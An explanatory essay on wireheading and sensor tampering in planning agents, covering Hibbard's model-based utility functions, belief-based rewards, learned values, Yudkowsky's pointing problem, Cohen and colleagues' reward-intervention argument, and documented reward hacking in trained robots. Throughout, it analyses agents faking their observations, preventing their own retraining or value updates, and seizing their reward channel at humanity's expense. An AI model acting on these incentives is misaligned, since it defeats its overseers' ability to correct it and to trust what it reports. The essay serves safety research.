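λ(h) = the q that maximizes P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|).

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and |q| is the length of the program, so shorter programs have an advantage. In the second step, the agent considers every sequence z of hidden states that the program might have gone through, and averages their utilities:

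u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

If u_q counts the diamonds on the tray at the end of z, then u(h) is the believed count. The same program q also predicts which images will arrive, so the equality from the last section applies. The agent therefore cannot expect to raise its score by sliding in the photograph.

The designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to a variable in the model. They write a description instead, and a matching program later looks for something in the model that fits. For example, they might describe a particular person with a name, an address and some pictures.

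### The example with three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step:

- s becomes "r xor v" (true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true) with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01;
- r takes the previous value of s;
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent can see s and v but not r. At each step it guesses the current value of r, scoring 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It also controls a switch, which is a simple delusion box. When the switch is on, the agent sees two values of its own choosing instead of the real s and v. Nothing the agent does affects s, r or v themselves.

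The agent first learns a model of its environment during a training period. Apart from the 1% reversals, the values it sees usually repeat every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few for a cycle of seven, so the model needs a variable that the agent does not see. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually continues as if nothing had happened, so its position must be stored in something the agent does not observe. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules fitted. The learned model therefore contains a counterpart of r, along with the rule that the switch replaces what the agent sees. The goal description, "the environment variable that is not observed", matches r.

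With the switch off, the agent can guess perfectly, because r is always what s was one step earlier, and the agent saw that value. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book that repeats the example, gives the accuracy as 99%, but its equations imply 100%. The figure of 99% is correct for a guess made after one step with the switch on. The agent then has to work out the value of s it missed from earlier values, and there is a 1% chance that s was reversed. After a longer blind period, the accuracy is

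(1 + 0.98^m) / 2,

where m is the number of missed steps at which a reversal would change the answer, which is four in every seven. After 7 blind steps the accuracy is 96%, after 70 it is 72%, and in the end it falls to 50%, no better than chance. Turning the switch on never improves a guess and sooner or later makes guesses worse, so the agent leaves it off.

Hibbard's general explanation is that such agents need accurate estimates to score well, so they have to keep observing. This is true when the score depends on the agent's guess, but a count of diamonds doesn't depend on a guess. Suppose the agent scored 1 whenever r was true, whatever it guessed. In the long run r is true half the time and no action changes that, so the agent would average 0.5 with the switch on or off. It would have no reason to fake its observations or to keep them accurate. The same is true of the tray robot once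 it no longer needs its camera to fetch stones.

In a second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent can see, so a careless learner might confuse the variable with its image. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random, and the agent scores by predicting the next value. It can be certain of three values in four and has an even chance of guessing the other, so it can average 0.875. If its observations were overwritten, it would average 0.5. The agent learns that the variable and the observation are different because the old value reappears whenever the overwriting stops. A tray robot could learn this by sliding the photograph in and out a few times. The empty tray would reappear each time, and the simplest explanation is that it was there all along.

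### What the examples leave open

Hibbard says his examples are not a proof about a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it no longer has any use for its observations. In his book, he replies that no agent can reach this point because our universe is fundamentally random. But even if the universe is random, a tray in a quiet room is almost deterministic. If the chance that a diamond disappears overnight is one in a million, the robot has very little reason to check in the morning.

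In practice, the goal description may also match nothing in the learned model, or match several things. The agent then fails or keeps exploring for a match. Hibbard considers this unavoidable, since designers who know nothing about an environment can't write a sensible goal for it, but he expects designers of agents in the physical world to know enough. A fixed schema makes matching easier because people name the variable "diamonds on tray" in advance, although the name alone does not guarantee that a learned model will use the variable for diamonds.

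A commenter on *Save the princess* raised a deeper problem. If the world is too complicated for the agent to simulate exactly, all its models are approximations. The agent selects them for predicting sensor data well, and there is no general reason why they should also predict utility well. Hibbard's example avoids this problem because the value of r passes one step later to v, which the agent sees, so any good predictor of the observations has to keep track of r. More generally, Everitt and colleagues say that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Their grid meets this condition because the fake diamonds all vanish when the agent tries to add a fifth, and a model that has kept track of the real ones can then predict what the agent will see. If the robot dropped its diamonds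 down a shaft that nobody would ever open, training on images would not encourage a model to keep counting them.

### Which model should judge a plan?

Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model, so its score for a plan can depend on whether it uses the model it has now or the one it will have later. Suppose the tray robot finds a sealed box. It gives 60% to a model in which the box is empty and 40% to a model in which it holds ten diamonds, so for now it scores the box as empty. A test always reports "full" if the box is full, but also does so 60% of the time if the box is empty. After a report of "full", the relative weights are 0.4 for the full box and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the empty one, so the robot would switch models and score the box as holding ten diamonds.

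A robot that judged plans by its future model would therefore value the crude test. Under its present model, the box is empty but the test has a 60% chance of reporting "full", so the test's expected score is 6. This is the threshold trick from the last section, with models in place of stones. Hibbard's book prevents this by giving the utility function two arguments: the real history so far, which determines the model, and the imagined future, which the agent scores with that model. The test then has an expected score of 0, because the present model scores the box at 0 whatever the test reports.

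Scoring imagined futures by present standards also gives an agent a reason not to change those standards. Hibbard proved that his agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function, provided that:

- it discounts the future at a constant rate;
- its environment can neither read nor alter its program;
- it modifies itself only for a strict improvement.

The agent evaluates the rewrite with its current function, and a successor with different goals can't score higher on that function than one that keeps it.

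This stability becomes a problem when the designers want to make changes. A learned model is only an approximation, so Hibbard wants the agent to refit it as data accumulates and recompute the utility function from it. He acknowledges that the agent might find that removing these updates would better satisfy its present utility function. One remedy he suggests is to use two systems. The first only learns and reports a model, based on watching people interact with many separate assistants. The second uses that model to act.

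### Belief-based rewards and retraining

Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem with their causal diagrams. In their version of Hibbard's proposal, which they call belief-based rewards, the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input. The belief state summarises the agent's history, and the agent uses it to predict what it will observe. It could be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. Observations affect the reward only by changing the agent's beliefs.

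The reward function then depends on how the model encodes its beliefs. A model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), then represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. An unchanged reward function would now reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency*, because the agent's later actions pursue a different objective from its earlier ones.

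An agent can take such changes into account when it plans, or ignore them. Everitt and colleagues show the difference by comparing three kinds of agent in a grid where the changes affect the reward function itself. At first the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but the user corrects this if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on two squares that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

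| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and takes future changes into account | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the squares, and ends up collecting diamonds |

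The agent in the last row plans as if it will always have its current reward function. It therefore has no incentive to avoid the user, and it starts collecting diamonds once the user corrects it.

Their Claims 8 and 9 apply the same distinction to the predictive model. Under Claim 8, an agent that takes future changes into account may have an incentive to preserve its model, though it could also accept a new model and adjust the reward function to match. Under Claim 9, an agent that ignores future changes has no incentive to influence its model.

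Suppose the tray robot's model mistakes cut glass for diamond, and the engineers plan to retrain it tonight. A robot that takes this into account can predict that it will stop fetching glass tomorrow. Its present model counts that as fewer diamonds, so the robot has a reason to prevent the retraining. A robot that ignores the change has no such reason, but it also has no reason to protect a good model from an accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the better design depends on which danger matters more. They suggest that the training method may determine which kind of agent results. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent takes, may take changes into account, while Q-learning, which assumes that later actions will be the best ones by its current estimates, may ignore them.

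Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Designers can easily violate the second assumption by accident. If engineers watch the robot's believed count on a screen and bring more stones whenever it is low, the robot could gain by altering its model to show a low count.

Claim 9 also requires the agent to plan as if it will choose all its future actions using its present model and will learn nothing about the world from seeing how the model changes. Without the second assumption, the agent could learn about the world from being retrained. For example, if the engineers start training the model to recognize glass, there is probably glass in the drawer.

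Even when these conditions hold, Claim 9 shows only that the agent has no reason to tamper with its model. Belief-based rewards prevent tampering with the observations as well only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may find and aim for belief states that the reward function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that an agent that leaves its model alone also keeps the relationship between the world and its beliefs stable, so people could in principle work out what each belief state means. With a schema, reading the count is a simple lookup. If the belief state is a long list of numbers inside a neural network, the designers will probably have to train another network to read it, and that network can make mistakes just as the recognizer can.

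### If the model is wrong

An obvious objection to Hibbard's remedy is that it depends on an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replied that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. He gave the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

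Planning has a larger effect than the reply implies. Mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer does not make drying one's hair more attractive, so the mistake causes harm only if the pistol happens to be at hand. A model that mistakes a photograph for ten diamonds gives a high score to every plan that uses the photograph, so the planner will look for such a photograph.

*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* argues that an agent might know about such an error and still leave it in place. The essay imagines designers who deliberately give an agent's model the false belief that certain forbidden actions lead to disaster. The agent has enough information to discover that the belief is false, and it considers removing it. But it evaluates the edit using its present model, which predicts that the edited agent would take forbidden actions and cause a disaster, so it decides against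 the edit. The false belief helps the designers in this story, but a robot's belief that photographs are diamonds would persist for the same reason. The robot's present model predicts that correcting the belief would only make the robot stop collecting photographs, which that model counts as diamonds.

Ordinary learning can still remove the error. Hibbard points out that his agent chooses its model by how well it explains past evidence, regardless of the utility it would bring. New evidence therefore changes the model even if the change lowers the score. But the agent has to observe that evidence first, and a robot that believes its photograph is ten diamonds has little reason to move it and look underneath.

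### Agents that learn what to value

In Hibbard's approach, designers write the utility function themselves, at least as a description. Many reinforcement learning agents instead have to learn what to value from a reward signal. Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers when such an agent, if it has a world model and can plan, will try to take control of that signal. His main example is the human brain.

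The planner in these agents cannot test imagined plans on the real reward function. It has only a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be, expressed in the concepts of its world model. Whenever the reward differs from the prediction, a separate, simple process adjusts this estimate by crediting the difference to whatever the agent was considering at the time. The planner therefore pursues whatever has received credit, which may or may not include the reward signal itself.

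Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent prefers more reward, all else being equal, from a strong drive, in which it cares only about reward. He expects the weak drive to be more likely because food, friendship and other things also receive credit. He lists three factors that affect whether a drive appears and how strong it is.

The first is timing. If credit goes mostly to things the agent noticed just before the surprise, the reward signal comes slightly too late to get much credit.

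Byrnes calls the second "finders keepers". The adjustment depends on the error,

error = actual reward − predicted reward,

so once some concept predicts the reward well, the adjustments stop. A child learns early on that eating candy is rewarding. An adult may later learn that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward, but this knowledge doesn't make the signals themselves appealing. If the tray robot gets its reward from the recognized count and learns to value "diamonds on the tray" first, it can similarly find out how the recognizer works without coming to value its output.

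Third, the learning process may be biased towards simple patterns in the sensor data over abstract concepts, which would favour the camera image over the diamonds.

An accident could undo the protection of "finders keepers". If the photograph slips under the lens while the robot expects a count of 0, the recognizer outputs 10, and the error is 10. The adjustment process may then give credit to the photograph, the lens, or the reported count. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent it. The essay on optimization inside the mind describes an agent offered an action with an enormous, endless reward. The agent predicts that the reward would gradually overwrite everything else it values, so it judges by its current values that the action would be a blunder. Hibbard gives much the same reason for not taking methamphetamine, which would stop him caring about his health and his wife, as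 he does now. Both arguments depend on foreseeing the effect, so neither helps an agent that discovers it by accident.

Byrnes criticizes experts for writing as if reinforcement learning agents plan to maximize future reward, and cites the paper by Armstrong and colleagues on learning reward functions as an example. The criticism applies to a planner that relies on a learned estimate, but not to AIXI or Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer, which by definition calculate the expected reward of each plan. Byrnes considers it an open question whether a trained robot would try to take over its own reward button, and says the answer depends on how its training went.

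Byrnes expects that, by default, such a planner will sabotage the process that adjusts its values once it understands what the process does. This is the incentive in Claim 8, applied to values instead of the predictive model. To prevent wireheading, he suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fixing that concept's value at neutral. This would require tools for finding a particular concept inside a learned model.

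## What if the world model was learned from recognizer outputs?

Hibbard's remedy scores the states that a model predicts, so it works only if the model's diamond variable tracks diamonds. Systems like VisualPredicator learn their models from a log of past actions. To fit a rule for an action, the learning program needs the value of each schema variable before and after the action. If the recognizer supplies those values, the rules predict the recognizer's outputs, even if the variable is named "diamonds on tray".

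### The display beside the tray

Suppose the tray robot spends a day trying out its actions to collect training data. A small display stands beside the tray, in view of the camera, and shows a picture of five diamonds when it is on. The recognizer counts those as well. This is a misreading, since taking one real diamond off the tray would still lower the report by one. There is also a scale under the tray. Each diamond weighs 0.2 grams, so dividing the weight by 0.2 gives a second count. The log shows these changes:

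| Action | True count | Count from camera | Count from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a diamond | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Switch on the display | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Rest the arm on the tray | 0 | 0 | +250 |

A program that fits its rules to the camera's counts learns that switching on the display adds five diamonds. If the robot has time for three actions, the predicted count is 3 for three fetches and 7 for switching on the display and fetching twice, so the planner switches on the display. It doesn't need to predict a camera image or a future reading, because the rule already includes the five diamonds.

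The designers wanted the rule for an action a to give the expected change in the true count, E[N′ − N | a]. The program instead learned E[f(o′) − f(o) | a], where o and o′ are the images before and after the action. For the actions in the log, the predicted count is therefore the expected recognized count, which is the score that favoured the photograph. Checking the law of total expectation doesn't reveal the problem, because an estimator that uses the same rules will also count the five diamonds as real.

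Suppose the program uses the scale's counts, and the arm never touched the tray during training. The model then predicts that the display adds nothing to the count, so the planner chooses three fetches. The robot may still read its starting count from the camera, which will be five too high if someone has left the display on. But that error is the same for every plan, so the ranking doesn't change. The labels in the training log therefore matter more here than the readings at the time of planning.

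If the arm did rest on the tray during training, the planner will lean on the tray, because the learned rule for leaning predicts 250 diamonds. Using the smaller of the two counts as the score doesn't solve this. A model with separate rules for each count predicts that switching on the display, leaning on the tray and fetching one diamond will give a camera count of 6 and a scale count of 251. The resulting score of 6 is still higher than the score for three fetches. Because planners can combine rules, the planner can find this combination even if it never occurred in training.

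A planner with learned rules is still more limited than one that predicts images and maximizes the recognized count directly. If nothing like the photograph trick happened during training, the rules will not include it. A neural network might generalize from the display to the photograph, but a rule that covers only the display cannot. If someone unplugs the display, the planner will also keep predicting five diamonds from it until the program refits the rule.

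### What refitting corrects

Liang and colleagues describe how VisualPredicator fits its rules. The program evaluates every predicate on the states before and after each logged action. It treats facts found only after the action as added by it, and facts found only before as deleted. The program then groups the uses of each skill by their effects, makes a rule for each group, and searches for preconditions that separate the group from the rest. If the vision-language model evaluates a predicate incorrectly on the image from after the action, the program can record that error as an effect of the action.

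The search favours short preconditions. An older method treats every fact that was true each time a skill worked as a precondition. A robot that practised with a single cup would therefore learn that the kettle must be in the coffee machine when it pours. With several cups, it would put the kettle back before filling each one. Short preconditions avoid this and make the robot more likely to try skills in new situations.

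A version of this program that handled counts would probably make a different mistake with the display. If the robot had only pressed the switch while the display was off, the program would learn a rule with no precondition, because that is the shortest rule that fits the log. The planner would then predict that pressing the switch ten times would add 50 diamonds. When the robot tried this, the second press would add nothing to the recognized count, and the program would learn that the display has to be off first.

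The new rule predicts the recognizer's reports more accurately, but not the number of real diamonds. Further practice only confirms the rule, because it predicts five more diamonds and the log records five more. VisualPredicator's training loop learns from plans that fail and ends once none do, and the display plan never counts as a failure because the log matches the prediction.

### No type for a picture

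A person reading the log could explain the extra five as pictures, but a model with a fixed schema can do so only if the schema has a type for pictures. Suppose its types are diamond, glass stone, tray, drawer and display. If the recognizer reports the pictured diamonds as diamonds, the model learns that the display creates diamonds, which gives the planner an incentive to use it. There is no such incentive if the recognizer reports them as glass stones or leaves them out, because the model then learns that the display creates glass stones or does nothing. A missing type therefore harms the goal only if the closest remaining type is the one the planner maximizes. But a picture of a diamond probably looks more like a diamond than like anything else on the list.

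A faulty camera is harder to describe than a picture, because it isn't an object in the scene. Suppose the camera freezes on the same image whenever a certain lamp is on. If the robot takes a diamond off the tray while the lamp is on, the recognized count doesn't change. A program like VisualPredicator's would detect that removing a diamond lowers the count only some of the time, and would search for a fact that separates the two cases. If the schema has no variable for the state of the camera, the lamp is the best available explanation. The model now implies that the robot can remove a diamond with the lamp on without lowering the count, switch the lamp off, and put the diamond back to raise the count by one. By repeating these steps, the planner could predict any number of diamonds from a single stone. The first attempt would reveal the mistake, because the count would return to its old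 value, but a model that had stopped learning would keep the rule.

VisualPredicator's schema is only partly fixed, since the system could propose a new predicate such as "is a picture". Early in training, it keeps predicates that help predict which skills will succeed. That predicate would therefore be useful to a robot that kept trying to pick up pictured diamonds, but not to one that only counted them.

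The schema also limits what the planner can exploit. A planner whose model represents only stones, a tray and a display can't compute which pixel pattern would produce the highest report, because the model doesn't represent pixels.

### AIXI-atomic makes the opposite mistake

Arbital's AIXI-atomic is an extreme case of a schema that cannot describe the world. It explains quantum experiments by an imaginary computer that feeds its webcam. Without that computer, a world of classical atoms would have to produce the same results by coincidence, so the explanation has some basis, though it seems silly to us.

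Unlike the tray robot, which mistakes pictures for real diamonds, AIXI-atomic wrongly believes that a computer controls its camera and that the world it sees is only an image. It has no plan to tamper with the camera itself. Its sensors work, it has no recognizer to fool, and it gains nothing from images of diamonds because it wants diamonds in the universe it imagines around that computer. A better recognizer or a sealed camera would not help, because the error is in its list of possible worlds.

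According to Arbital, the agent would ideally learn about protons, redefine carbon atoms as atoms with six protons, and go on making diamond. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and has no formula for it. The new description can also reveal cases that the old goal doesn't cover, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon.

The link between a goal and a model can break even without new physics. Arbital predicts that an agent would first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. If the tray robot's model stopped listing individual stones and stored only how full the tray was, a function that counts the stones in the list would return zero.

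Christiano replies that a system can keep the meaning of its words when its model of physics changes if it learns from perception what those words refer to. This seems a good answer to the problem with AIXI-atomic, whose designers fixed the meaning of "carbon" in advance. It helps less with the tray robot, which learned from perception what adds to "diamonds on tray", including that the display does. A system with broader knowledge might well recognize a picture on a screen as a picture. That would remove this particular error from the labels, but the system's rules would still be about the labels rather than the diamonds.

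### Pointing at a strawberry

Arbital calls a learner's goal concept *sensory* rather than *causal* when the learner mistakes the pixels in a webcam image for the strawberry itself. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky argues that a learner that looks for causes can still choose the wrong one.

In his example, one person places objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam. A second person watches and presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry. The button presses are the labels from which an AI is supposed to learn what a strawberry is. Each label results from a chain of causes:

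strawberry on pedestal → second person sees it → that person judges it to be a strawberry → button.

The teachers mean the first link, but a concept based on a later link will predict the labels at least as well. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while there is a scarf on the pedestal. A theory about what makes people press buttons can explain this label, which no theory about strawberries can. It also explains the ordinary labels, since real strawberries make people press the button too. An AI that has learned the later concept could achieve its goal with a plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

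The tray robot's labels have a similar chain, from diamonds to image to recognized count. Information theory gives an exact version of the argument. Let N be the true count, O the image and L the label. If the diamonds affect the label only through the image, then

I(N; L) ≤ I(O; L),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal only if the image says nothing more about the label once you know the true count. That is the case when every label is correct. The image gives better predictions when the recognizer makes mistakes that depend on what is in view, as it does with the display.

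A program may not learn the concept that best predicts its labels, because many learning methods also favour simple explanations. Suppose one label in a thousand is wrong. A model that includes only the true count has to treat the errors as random, which adds about 0.0114 bits of surprise per label. Suppose a second model also describes the recognizer and predicts every error, but takes 200 more bits to write down. Its better predictions make up for the extra length after about 17,500 labels (200/0.0114), or about 1,400 if 2% of the labels are wrong. With fewer labels, such learning methods favour the simpler concept of a diamond.

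This limits Yudkowsky's argument, but less so as the agent gains experience, because the errors keep accumulating while the 200 bits stay fixed. An agent that already has to understand cameras and people for other reasons will also need fewer extra bits. Yudkowsky expects the trouble to begin when a system that understood only strawberries during development comes to understand its teachers.

The argument matters most for systems that can choose their own concepts. A planner with a fixed schema can go wrong even if the argument doesn't apply to it. The program that filled in the log stored the recognizer's report in the variable called "diamonds on tray". The model has no separate variable for the true count, so a preference for simpler models cannot lead the planner to use one. Hibbard's learner could separate a hidden variable from its image because it treated observations as evidence about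 hidden variables rather than as their values.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem may be solvable. A learning method might put everything about the second person's psychology in one part of the causal model and define the strawberry without using that part. But the concept of a strawberry might then come to include more and more complicated properties of the object, until it described whatever fools the second person.

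Arbital also considers defining diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which requires a model that represents causes explicitly. It credits Christiano with a strange objection to this definition. Distant superintelligences could simulate many copies of the agent, leaving it unable to tell whether it was one of them. The most probable cause of its images would then be whatever the simulators chose. The objection applies only to an agent advanced enough to think about such superintelligences.

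Arbital proposes a test for progress on this problem. The learner must be able to form concepts about its sensor data or the causes of that data, and to fake its own input. It passes if it still pursues the real object. Yudkowsky would add a teacher who makes regular mistakes, and new ways to press the button that appear only after training. VisualPredicator's coffee task doesn't test this because none of the robot's five skills acts on the camera.

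### Agents that test where their reward comes from

Yudkowsky's argument relies on errors in the labels. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a related argument that works even if every past signal was correct. They consider an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward.

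Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses fit all the past rewards:

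- **Distal:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **Proximal:** the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent will try to control what the camera sees. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so a powerful enough agent would leave no energy for us.

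Yudkowsky noticed the same problem with experiments. If an AI presses the button itself to test whether "strawberry" means the fruit or the button press, the result will favour the button press.

According to Cohen, the argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do, and that it understands when gathering information is worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent does not start out nearly certain of the distal hypothesis and that experiments have little downside. The catastrophic conclusion further requires that the agent be able to gain enough power. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that meet it.

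The third assumption requires less than it may seem to. In a forum comment, Cohen argues that even if the intended hypothesis is quite a bit more plausible, an agent that plans far ahead would still find the other worth testing if the test sacrificed little reward. Suppose honest work earns the tray robot a reward of 2 an hour, and the photograph would earn 10 an hour if the reward depends on the camera. The robot thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it does, and a test would take one hour away from honest work. On average, the test then gains 0.001 × (10 − 2) = 0.008 for each remaining hour, which more than makes up for the lost reward of 2 if the robot has more than 250 hours left.

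Cohen considers a chess program an exception. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game, so the program would not test the more complex one. It is also hard to see how it could do so by moving pawns.

Designers could try to rule out the proximal hypothesis by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, in which the reward equals the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. Many such exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated to consider, and he would like people to study whether this could work.

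### Does the argument apply to a planner with a fixed goal?

Cohen and colleagues' argument doesn't apply directly to the tray planner. Their agent experiments because it is uncertain what its reward depends on. The tray planner's goal is the value of a variable, and it isn't uncertain about that, so it would have no reason to hold a piece of paper in front of the camera to learn what the variable means.

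Training can lead to a similar result even if the planner never experiments deliberately. If the display comes on once by accident while the robot is collecting data, the recognized count rises by five, and the learning program treats this as a real increase in the number of diamonds. Refitting the rule to this data has the same effect as the agent changing its mind. The agent doesn't need to be very intelligent or plan far ahead for this to happen.

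The source of the labels also determines which hypothesis the data rule out. If the labels come from the scale, putting a photograph in front of the camera doesn't change the log, which refutes the hypothesis that the count depends on the camera. According to Cohen and colleagues, "no observation can refute" the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal. But designers can choose the signal, and for the tray robot they can at least choose one that its available actions don't affect.

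Another objection to arguments about reward comes from the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which disputes that trained agents aim for reward. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. A later note restricts this claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. The claim therefore doesn't cover a planner that searches explicitly for the highest predicted count. That planner will pursue whatever the count variable measures, because its designers wrote the search that way.

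### Where current systems get their labels

Whether a system can have the display problem depends on who or what fills in its training log. This varies among recent planners with symbolic models.

VisualPredicator gets many of its labels from a recognizer, although it runs in PyBullet, a physics simulator that tracks every object's position. Liang and colleagues compared it with a version that could use only object features such as positions. That version couldn't reliably determine whether the jug was in the coffee machine, so the recognizer's labels were useful despite their errors.

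The context that VisualPredicator adds to its questions may also affect the labels because it includes the last action. When the arm hides the jug's handle, the vision-language model can infer whether the robot is holding the jug from the fact that the last action was "pick up the jug". This probably makes the answers more accurate, but the rule for picking up a jug may then be based partly on the effect that the action's name suggests.

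Two features of the system limit the damage. Liang and colleagues assume that the robot can tell whether a skill has worked, so the log's record of successes and failures doesn't depend on the vision-language model's answers about objects. The system uses this record when it selects predicates and preconditions. If the vision-language model wrongly classifies a block as light enough to lift, the failed attempt to lift it counts against the predicate. The system also receives a list of the objects in each task in advance. A picture of five diamonds could change the answers about existing stones, but it could not add five stones to the list. A diamond-counting system that let its recognizer add objects would lack that protection.

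Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, use a different source of labels. Their system, IVNTR, receives the state of every object as numbers, along with a function that computes exactly how each action changes that state. A hand-designed planner supplies 500 to 2,000 simulated demonstrations per environment. IVNTR invents its own predicates by guessing how each action affects a new predicate, writing +1 if the action makes it true, −1 if it makes it false and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. A guess of +1 labels the state before the action "false" and the state after it "true". IVNTR trains a neural network on these labels and drops the guess if the network's error stays high.

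In one example, IVNTR tests the hypothesis that looking at an object and grasping it both make a predicate true. In the demonstrations, the robot grasps right after looking. The state between the two actions is therefore labeled "true" because it follows looking and "false" because it precedes grasping. No network can fit both labels, so IVNTR rejects the hypothesis.

The same check could catch the display's false effect, depending on what the network receives. Suppose one of IVNTR's candidate effects is that switching on the display makes "stone 7 is on the tray" true. If the network receives only the simulated positions of the stone and the tray, its input is the same before and after, but the labels differ, so the error stays high and the candidate fails. If the network receives camera images instead, it can learn to match the labels using the picture on the display. Li and colleagues'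 method accepts images and point clouds as well as positions.

The planner, trained in simulation, also ran on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In one group of tasks, it succeeded in 77.8% of attempts on average, compared with 83.3% for a planner engineered by hand. In a second, harder group, the figures were 54.6% and 59.2%. The real robot could misperceive its surroundings and get its starting state wrong, but this could not change the predicates that IVNTR had already learned.

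*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2025) uses a language model to extract rules about actions, along with graphs of facts and scenes, from records of an agent's exploration. The system turns these into program code that constrains what the agent does. It solved 98% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a set of simulated indoor environments, after four rounds of learning. The language model can only extract what the records contain, so a rule about diamonds is about the simulator's diamonds if the records describe the simulator's own state, but about an image recognizer's descriptions if the recognizer wrote them. In that second case, a person can more easily notice that a display appears to create diamonds because the rule is readable code.

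Some systems avoid the problem by not learning these rules from a recognizer. SYMBOLIZER uses a simulator to predict what actions do, so a misread image can give it a wrong starting state but not a wrong rule. This requires a simulator of the task. Liang and colleagues hope to extend VisualPredicator to real environments, where nobody has a list of the true states and a person or an instrument has to supply every label.

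## Do trained systems exploit perception errors in practice?

Trained systems do exploit perception errors, and researchers have documented cases since at least 2017. Nearly all the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* (a network that turns camera images directly into movements) attempts a task many times. Training then makes the movements that earned more reward more likely. If a person or a model assigns the reward by watching the robot on video, that observer acts as the recognizer.

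In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. An OpenAI blog post about the work describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. This is close to perception tampering, because the image from that angle looks much the same whether or not the hand is holding anything.

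*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) contains a clear case of tampering in a toy world. An agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. Every tomato looks watered while the agent stands on a square with a bucket. Two standard learning algorithms learned to use the bucket. But the designers had put the bucket there, so the result shows only that agents will tamper when it is easy.

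### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

By 2026, robotics researchers were using vision-language models to supply rewards, and several teams measured what policies learned from them. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes the instruction and eight frames of an attempt and outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded.

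An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a *wrong-object failure* is a failed attempt that opens it more than 20 mm further. The simulator tracks every drawer, so the team could count both outcomes without relying on Robometer.

Luo and colleagues took a policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it with Robometer as the reward in five runs of 5,040 attempts each. In another five runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Fine-tuning with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Fine-tuning with the simulator's measure raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

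The team then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, making 120 attempts for each row of this table. The last row describes a repair explained below.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
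| Simulator's true signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
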